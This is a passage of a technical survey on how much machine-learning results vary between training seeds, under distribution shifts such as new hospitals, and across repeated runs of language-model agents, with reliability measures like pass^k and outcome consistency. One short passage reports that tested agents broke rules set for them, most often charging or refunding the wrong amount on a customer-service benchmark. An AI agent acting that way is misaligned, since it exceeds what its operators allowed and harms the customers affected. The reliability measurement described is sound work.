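The main evidence for the first side comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and varied the settings, the amount of data, the length of training and the random seed. They then plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

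The fit is closest after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages has to bend somewhere. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

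CIFAR-10.1 is a second set of photographs that researchers collected by closely following the procedure for CIFAR-10. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates a line relating probit-transformed accuracy on the two sets, with slope a = 0.842 and intercept b = −0.216. A model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore reach 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 95% should reach 87.9%, so the better model should stay ahead even though both lose accuracy.

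The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line explains. The satellite, wildlife and tissue images come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with distribution shifts from real applications.

| Training data | New conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a new collection | 0.995 |
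| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | random pixel noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | another hospital | 0.40 |

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified example. Two categories form clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). Under the shift, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. This gives

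$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and a line remains. The term can matter if the shift isn't random with respect to the classifier, for instance if it changes a cue that some models rely on more than others. The example also assumes that the clouds keep their shape, which isn't true under random pixel noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

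They conjecture that for shifts such as the one to CIFAR-10.1, the line predicts every normally trained model's accuracy on the new data to within one percentage point. If so, two runs with the same accuracy on familiar data could differ by at most two points on the new data, regardless of their seeds.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line takes labelled data from the new conditions, which is what developers usually lack. Baek and colleagues get round this by measuring how often two networks give the same prediction, which requires no labels. For shifts where accuracy followed a line, agreement between networks followed one too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Their simpler method has four steps:

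1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on labelled familiar data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the share of inputs on which they agree, once on familiar data and once on unlabelled new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to these shares and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Put each network's familiar accuracy into the equation of that line to estimate its new accuracy.

If three pairs of networks agree on 90%, 85% and 80% of familiar inputs and on 79.5%, 73.5% and 68.2% of new ones, the line fitted to these rates after a probit transform has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. Under the same line, a network that is 93% accurate on familiar data has an estimated accuracy of 83.7% on new data.

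This method gives equally accurate runs the same estimate, so it cannot help a developer choose between them. A second version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. If two networks have familiar accuracies A₁ and A₂, new accuracies A₁′ and A₂′, and agreement rates G on familiar data and G′ on new data, then

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1')+\Phi^{-1}(A_2')}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(G') + a\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1)+\Phi^{-1}(A_2)}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(G)\right]$$

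Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. A network that agrees less with the others on new data gets a lower accuracy estimate, even if it is as accurate as they are on familiar data.

The second version's average error was about 2 points or less on seven of the eight shifts where agreement followed a strong line, and 3.9 points on the other. The error was larger on Camelyon17 (5.5 points) and the wildlife photographs (5.0), but developers could have anticipated this because agreement did not follow a clear line on either (R² of 0.23 and 0.42). The method can also use checkpoints from a single training run instead of separate networks, which takes less compute. The average error was then 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

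Agreement cannot reveal a change in what counts as the right answer. If a new hospital classes some borderline tissue as tumour that the old one classed as normal, the images, predictions and agreement rates stay the same while accuracy falls. *WILDS* notes that many shifts in medicine involve such changes, for example in clinical procedures or the definition of a label.

### Five hospitals

Camelyon17 is the hardest case for the first side. It consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supplied the training images, and two others supplied the test images. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan their slides.

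In the *WILDS* experiments, networks trained with different seeds averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. At the final test hospital they averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Because of this variation, *WILDS* recommends ten seeds for Camelyon17 instead of the usual three. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) takes the spread as a sign that the ordinary training images leave the task severely underspecified. Miller and colleagues trained a more varied set of models. Those with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one.

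The spread at the training hospitals may be so large because *WILDS* chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy at the first unseen hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) instead chose its checkpoint by accuracy on familiar data. Its network reached 96.6% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at the first unseen hospital and 67.3% at the second.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) lists the means and standard deviations of results at both unseen hospitals, for ordinary training and for several methods meant to help models handle data from new sources.

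| Training method | First unseen hospital | Second unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 ± 3.1% | 70.3 ± 6.4% |
| IRM | 86.2 ± 1.4% | 64.2 ± 8.1% |
| IB-IRM | 80.5 ± 0.4% | 68.9 ± 6.1% |
| V-REx | 82.3 ± 1.3% | 71.5 ± 8.3% |
| CORAL | 86.2 ± 1.4% | 59.5 ± 7.7% |
| Fish | 83.9 ± 1.2% | 74.7 ± 7.1% |

IB-IRM was almost perfectly stable at the first unseen hospital but varied by 6.1 points at the second. The two methods with the best averages at the first hospital had the worst averages at the second. Stability at one new site is therefore poor evidence of stability at the next. However, using the first hospital to choose checkpoints may have made the results there look steadier.

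The second hospital's 85,054 patches come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model will tend to get many of them right or wrong together, as with test sentences written from templates. Miller and colleagues imitated this with a CIFAR-10 test set made from altered copies of a few photographs, and accuracy on the shifted data varied more. Some of the 6.4-point spread may therefore reflect the small number of slides, and a different ten could have given a different spread.

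Most of the *WILDS* benchmark doesn't show the pattern D'Amour and colleagues describe. The paper sets aside two data sets whose shifted score covers only a small subgroup. For the other eight, it reports an average standard deviation of 2.0 points on familiar data and 2.6 under shift, and the individual figures in its table suggest an even smaller difference. *WILDS* suggests that training on data from several sources and using shifted data to choose models may have kept the spread down.

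### When better familiar accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, go further than D'Amour and colleagues by arguing that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under new conditions can move in opposite directions. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the new ones, a model that relies more on the background will do better on the first set and worse on the second.

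They tested this on Camelyon17 with ten networks that the benchmark's creators had trained from different seeds. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Accuracy at the new hospital differed between the ten original networks but depended little on the last layer's seed. But within almost every network, models that were slightly more accurate on familiar data were slightly less accurate at the new hospital, and this pattern came from the number of passes.

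Accuracy at the familiar hospitals covered such a narrow range that the pattern was hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models varied much more. As their accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, their accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, which suggests that beyond some point training only improves the fit to the familiar hospitals.

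Developers rarely train models with such a penalty, so those results show what can happen more than what usually happens. But Teney and colleagues also used standard methods on five further data sets, and in four of them found inverse relationships between accuracy on familiar and new data. On Waterbirds, the training run with the best accuracy on familiar data was often a poor choice for new data. Sagawa and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off on Waterbirds, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

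Earlier studies could have missed the inverse relationship because of how they plotted their results. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the points formed a vertical line. The models had similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy under new conditions, with no sign of an inverse relationship.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrongly labelled data, combined with nuisance features that have no bearing on the answer, can also be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under new conditions negative. A plausible reason is that a model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using some irrelevant detail of it. That detail may do little harm on familiar data but mislead the model when conditions change.

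### Very different models and nearly equal ones

The two sides can be reconciled if the line holds across models of very different accuracy but does little to predict differences between runs that are nearly equal. A calculation using the line for CIFAR-10.1, which has an R² of 0.995, supports this. If the models centre on 90% accuracy on familiar data, with one standard deviation either side covering 78% to 96%, a model at 90% will typically lie about 0.8 points above or below the line. The table keeps the line and this scatter the same and narrows only the range of models.

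| Familiar accuracy, one standard deviation either side of 90% | R² |
|---|---|
| 78% to 96% | 0.995 |
| 88% to 92% | 0.92 |
| 89.8% to 90.2% | 0.10 |
| 89.97% to 90.03% | 0.002 |

The third row shows a typical measured spread between runs of one pipeline, and the fourth matches Jordan's estimate of the real spread. Scores on familiar and new data can therefore fall on a nearly perfect line across a thousand models and still be almost unrelated among runs that differ only in their seed. A developer choosing between models that score 90% and 95% on familiar data can trust those scores. If the models score 90.0% and 90.2%, the expected difference on new data is about 0.3 points, well below the scatter.

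In the same example, the seed can have only a small effect. If models typically lie within 0.8 points of the line, equally accurate runs do too, so choosing among them can gain only a point or two. Jordan's networks are consistent with this, with a real standard deviation of about a quarter of a point on sketches. Equally accurate runs can differ greatly only under a shift where models scatter widely around the line.

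On Camelyon17, the line fails even between very different models. To see why, write a run's new accuracy on the probit scale as

$$z' = a z + b + u + v$$

where z is its familiar accuracy on the same scale, u is a deviation shared by all runs of one design, and v is the deviation of the single run. Miller and colleagues trained each Camelyon17 model ten times and averaged the results, which cuts the variance of v to a tenth. R² was 0.39, compared with 0.40 for single runs. Most of the scatter must therefore come from u, which has nothing to do with the seed.

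Part of u may come from how long each design was trained. When Miller and colleagues stopped each run at its best accuracy on familiar data instead of training to the end, R² for the averaged models rose to 0.77. This fits Teney and colleagues' finding that extra passes through the training data lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation also reduced the scatter but did not remove it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

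### Measuring at the new site, and measuring again

Camelyon17 is a benchmark, and the models tested on it did not diagnose patients. *WILDS* cites similar drops in performance at new hospitals or deployment sites for programs that read retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Even within one hospital, the choice of scanner or technician can affect a model significantly.

A lower score at a new site may also mean that the cases there are harder. To separate the two explanations, *WILDS* replaces some of the training data with data from the new conditions and tests again on the new conditions. In a task on microscope images of cells, accuracy on new experimental batches was 29.9% with the original training data and 39.8% with the mixed data, so about 10 points of the loss came from the shift. In records of police stops in New York, training on the locations and racial groups with the worst results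 didn't improve those results. *WILDS* concludes that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

A small labelled sample from the new site can be enough to choose a model. *Predicting is not Understanding* set aside fewer than 1,000 images, 1% of those from the final Camelyon17 hospital. Accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on that hospital's test set. However, the sample and the test set came from the same few slides, so a clinic should take its sample from as many patients as possible.

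Conditions also change after a model passes its first test. *WILDS* cites a study in which a model performed worse because a hospital changed its electronic health record system, and notes that COVID-19 changed the mix of chest X-rays. In its satellite task, models are trained to recognise land use in images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for models whose training data included some of the later images. The gap between regions did not appear until the later years, so a subgroup analysis at launch would not have shown it.

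For the satellite images, the linear fit was close (R² = 0.984) and the ranking of the models carried over to later years almost perfectly, but accuracy still fell. A developer who had chosen the best model would have needed new labels to learn how accurate it still was.

Repeated measurement can show when a fall began, which helps to connect it with a new scanner or a software change, but it requires a steady supply of labels. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with 80% probability, in a test at the 5% level, takes about 315 labelled cases. A clinic that runs this test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no real change, so it should use a stricter threshold or confirm each alarm on fresh cases.

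### Pretrained models

Developers train foundation models on very broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. This makes it harder to separate familiar conditions from new ones, because the "new" conditions may already have been in the pretraining data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data for CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection of photographs) and satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. Models that classified CIFAR-10 photographs without any fine-tuning lost less accuracy on new photographs than the usual line implied.

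*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually altered images, supports the first side. Larger models lost less accuracy on altered images, but size brought no further benefit once the analysis accounted for accuracy on unaltered images. In one family of models, the correlation between size and accuracy on altered images was −0.36 after this adjustment.

The results for language models are less orderly. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI. They then tested each model on seven other datasets. The table shows results from three runs of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Guessing scores 50%.

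| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 ± 0.1% | 86.0 ± 3.9% | 58.8 ± 5.6% | 49.7 ± 4.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0 ± 0.1% | 84.1 ± 5.1% | 66.7 ± 2.7% | 69.6 ± 0.9% |

Both models were extremely stable on familiar data and much less stable on most of the other test sets, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. OPT did well on MNLI but scored no better than chance on PAWS, so testing on only one shifted dataset would have been misleading.

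Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unusually well on one new collection also does unusually well on another. At each checkpoint, they used accuracy on familiar data to predict the score on every new collection, then recorded how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. These deviations did not consistently rise and fall together, as they would if models had a general ability to cope with new data. Deviations on the same two collections could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models. This agrees with the weak correlations between stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues found.

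The study covers one kind of task, and its models are small and old by 2026 standards. Successive checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence for the correlations than the same number of separate runs would.

The choice of score can also make models' results on old and new data fall on a line. If 95% of cases are negative in both datasets, every model that always answers "no" scores 95% on both. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tables of data converted into a language model's internal numbers, therefore also compares models by a score that gives every category equal weight.

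### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need many designs, many runs of each design and many new sites. Miller and colleagues tested many designs, but Camelyon17 has only two unseen hospitals. A research group could train ten designs of widely differing accuracy with 30 seeds each, choose every checkpoint using only accuracy on familiar data, and test all 300 models at ten unseen hospitals on random samples of patients. Applying Jordan's method of subtracting independent errors to patients instead of image patches would then separate real differences between runs from noise.

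If the first side is right, accuracy on familiar data will predict accuracy at each hospital to within about a point, and runs that are equally accurate on familiar data will barely differ at each hospital. If D'Amour and colleagues are right, large real differences will remain between runs of the same design. Large differences between the averages of designs that are equally accurate on familiar data would also count against the first side, but training with more seeds would not help a developer deal with them.

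The group should also check whether runs that do better than expected at one hospital do so at the others. Thirty runs are just enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability. With a correlation that high, a developer could test several runs at one new hospital and expect the best to keep part of its advantage elsewhere. If the correlation were near zero, every hospital would have to test the model on its own patients. Repeating the tests a year later would show whether the results at each hospital last.

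## Whether large language models and agents are more stable

Most of the models described so far are small enough to train dozens or even thousands of times. Developers usually do only one full training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, because a second would cost too much. Researchers therefore can't observe its run-to-run spread directly and rely on cheaper substitutes, none of which captures it fully.

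| Substitute | What varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models repeatedly | All the random choices in training | Behaviour that appears only in large models |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | Random choices in the last stage of training | Differences that arise in pretraining |
| Comparing checkpoints from the end of one run | The last steps of training | Solutions that another seed might have reached |
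| Executing the finished model repeatedly | Random choices and conditions during use | All variation from training |

Earlier experiments give some idea of how much the substitutes miss. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed more often when they shared a pretraining seed, so repeating only the fine-tuning probably understates the spread. *Signal and Noise* uses checkpoints from the end of one run. Ganesh and colleagues found that a similar shortcut worked well for fairness scores, though only in very small networks. But McCoy and colleagues' BERT models ended up in separate regions of low error, and late checkpoints from a single run would probably all lie in the same region.

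### Training small language models again

OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project, trains many small language models to plan larger ones. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the random seed affects such a small model's validation loss. This loss is the average of −ln p over held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (word or part of a word) that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

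They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, using five seeds. At the best settings, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, equivalent to a relative change of about 0.3% in the probability given to the right token. The validation set was so large that sampling noise made up only about 5% of the variance, the reverse of Jordan's result for fully trained image classifiers. The spread was up to three times as large with bigger training steps or smaller batches, which fits Jordan's finding that large steps make runs differ more.

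Sampling noise shrank as the models grew. Ajroldi and colleagues measured the spread between seeds only for the 50-million-parameter model, although their largest had 1.7 billion parameters, so their results do not show that larger models vary less between seeds.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports a similar figure from a second experiment, which tested five design changes in a model of about the same size. The experiment covered 16 combinations of the changes, with two seeds each. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats across runs of the same combination. Four of the changes lowered the loss by an average of 0.098, 0.051, 0.037 and 0.019 nats, so even the smallest gain was about five times that standard deviation. The fifth change made no clear difference.

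A statistical shortcut can overstate the spread as well as understate it. Before repeating the runs, Sengupta estimated the noise with a standard method that assumes most changes have no effect. Most of his changes did have an effect, so the estimate, about 0.020 nats, was nearly six times too high. At that noise level, he could not have distinguished the smallest of the four gains from chance.

In both experiments, small language models had a very stable average loss. But the loss averages over millions of tokens, and a particular skill or habit may affect only a few of them. So two models with almost the same loss could still answer certain questions differently.

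### Fine-tuning a larger model again

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows that the spread in answers can be large. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 36-billion-parameter model, to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
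| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, so they discarded five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one effect of 6.9 points because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of single runs.

With only three runs, the standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7, so the estimate that training variation was about twice the sampling error is rough. Two runs scored almost the same and the third much worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Formatting may explain part of the failure, because the worst run most often left out the requested final line. The scoring program looks for the answer on that line and searches the rest of the text only if the line is missing.

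Some habits were much steadier. All three models got the maximum score for reasoning in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability because a score at its maximum has little room to vary. The evidence comes from one configuration, and the researchers work for the company that released the models.

It is unclear whether safety-relevant behaviour varies more between seeds than accuracy does. The rate at which models failed to follow the instruction to include a final line varied by 38 points across the three seeds, five times as much as the average score. The results on gender stereotypes and fairness described earlier also suggest that safety-relevant behaviour can depend on the seed. But none of these experiments measured whether a model refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users. A developer could test this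 by fine-tuning one model with ten seeds and comparing the spread in refusal rates with the spread in accuracy, after subtracting sampling noise from both.

### Measuring repeated executions

Even one trained model can give different results on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund request in three runs and denies it in two others. This variation is much easier to study than variation between training runs, because anyone with access to the agent can run it again.

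Suppose an agent executes each of T tasks m times and succeeds c_t times on task t, so its success rate on that task is p̂_t = c_t/m. Two common measures are then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

For a single task, pass^k is the share of possible sets of k executions that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 executions, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

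The table compares two agents that both succeed 80% of the time on average. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task, while the predictable agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. The table also gives pass@5, the probability that at least one of five executions succeeds.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
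| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

A programmer who can test the agent's code automatically and retry should prefer the erratic agent, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should prefer the predictable one, as long as the company can identify which tasks to give to a person.

Five executions make an agent look steadier than it is. If it succeeds half the time on a task, its true consistency is 0, but five executions cannot split evenly. They score 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two, which averages 0.2. In general, if the true consistency is C, m executions give an average score of C + (1 − C)/m. A researcher can correct a measured score Ĉ with

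$$C_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{m\hat{C}-1}{m-1}$$

The corrected score is twice the self-consistency of Cooper and colleagues minus one, with repeated executions in place of separately trained models.

The same problem affects judgements about single tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that observed success rates differ between tasks even if the true rates are all the same. If each task is run five times, the erratic agent will succeed every time on about a third of them. A developer could easily mistake these for tasks it can do reliably, although its chance of success on each is still 80%.

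Milletarì and Kundu also split the uncertainty in an average success rate into a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to repeated executions, like the item and noise terms in Reveron-Fonseca's formula. With 100 tasks drawn at random from a larger population and one execution of each, the standard error is 4.0 points for both agents. Five executions of each task reduce it to 1.8 points for the erratic agent. The predictable agent's results never change between executions, so its standard error stays at 4.0 points and more tasks are needed to reduce it.

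### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent talks to users and changes their bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

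Each agent ran every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. At that setting, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency combines outcome consistency with how similar the agent's actions are between executions and how much its costs vary.
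- Robustness compares normal accuracy with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe errors. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so the overall trend shows little about whether agents repeat their successes.

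Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and even the newest ones did not improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

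Other parts of reliability did improve. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Recent models also broke fewer of the rules set for them. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Most models handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, but their failure test may have been mild. In their published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls run into a fault, and the testing software then retries up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent itself would therefore have to handle a failure in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

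Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between executions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, although their accuracy improved more than their reliability.

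The exact level of outcome consistency is less certain than these patterns. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft with 14 models, gave a range of 30% to 75%. That range may not hold, because the published version of the paper acknowledges a mistake in how an earlier draft stated the calculation.

### Coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected far more executions of fewer models. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check the agent's solutions. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 executions.

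Depending on the combination, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 4.2 points one time in twenty, so a two- or three-point improvement based on one run of each agent could easily be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. In principle, the model always picks the most likely word at that setting, but rounding and the way servers group requests can still change which word that is. Two runs of the agent often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Since each new word depends on everything before it, the agent then went on to a different solution. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes had a similar effect in training.

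A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold. Devstral 2, a larger coding model, was unaffected.

The next table compares one combination for each of these two models. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which some of five executions would succeed and others would fail.

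| Model and scaffold | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral 2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

Fewer than half of DeepSWE-preview's successes would be repeated on all four of four more attempts, compared with about three quarters of Devstral 2's. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that better agents are more consistent, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two cases, which also differ in their scaffold. The choice of scaffold matters a great deal, as Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the problems with nano-agent and only 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

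These figures also give a rough value for outcome consistency. Over five executions, a task scores 1 if all its results agree and 0.04 or 0.36 if they are mixed. DeepSWE-preview would therefore score between 0.64 and 0.76, and Devstral 2 between 0.74 and 0.83. Correcting for having only five executions lowers these ranges to 0.55–0.70 and 0.67–0.78.

Outcome consistency can in turn predict how much the whole benchmark score varies. The variance of one result is p(1 − p), which equals one minus (2p − 1)², divided by four. If results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score over T tasks is

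$$\sqrt{\frac{1-C}{4T}}$$

For 500 tasks, this gives 1.2 to 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.0 to 1.3 for Devstral 2. The observed values were 1.5 and 1.1. The spread is therefore about what independent chance on each task would produce, as with Jordan's fully trained networks, and there is no sign that some runs are systematically better than others.

### Why an agent fails at a task it has done before

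In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5, run ten times on each task, succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, therefore, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

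They also ran each task three times with each of six models. The last column is pass^3 divided by the average success rate, which gives the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will succeed on the next two runs.

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
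| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |

The more accurate models also repeated their successes more often, partly because an agent with a higher success rate on each task is more likely to succeed again.

Removing the model's randomness had mixed effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how the server groups requests. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. If nothing had varied between executions, pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate, but it was 8 to 13 points lower, so something outside the model, such as when items appeared on the screen, must have kept changing.

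Even cosmetic changes to the screen lowered pass^3 for some models. Claude's fell from 61.2% to 55.7% and GPT-5's from 45.4% to 41.6%, while Kimi's hardly changed. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant.

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers used each task's scoring program to rewrite its instructions so that they spelled out what would count as success. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%. Average success also rose, so these gains do not necessarily mean the agents became steadier. After one success, GPT-5's chance of succeeding twice more rose from 79% to 85%, but Kimi's stayed at about 70%.

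In another test, a simulated user told agents what they had got wrong and let them try again up to five times. GPT-5 and Kimi then both reached a pass^3 of 63%, and Claude reached 71%. With the same number of retries but no explanation, GPT-5 reached 56%, Kimi 50% and Claude 67%. The simulated user relied on the scoring program to recognise failures, which an ordinary user may not notice in time. Still, some of the apparent instability comes from agents guessing differently each time at what an unclear instruction means.

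### Are smaller models really as consistent?

On OSWorld, the more accurate models repeated their successes more often, while Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were as consistent as larger ones. Both results can be true because an agent that fails every time gets a high score for outcome consistency. In the table, a small agent rarely succeeds and a large one usually does.

| | Small agent | Large agent |
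|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 0% | 60% |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 20% | 30% |
| Tasks it never solves | 80% | 10% |
| Average success rate | 10% | 75% |
| pass^5 | 0.6% | 60.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The small agent is more consistent only because it fails at most tasks. Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent with an average success rate of a cannot have a true consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 10% or 90% and zero at 50%. As a weak agent improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency can therefore fall a long way, even though it is no less useful. If it then improves to 99%, its consistency must be at least 0.96.

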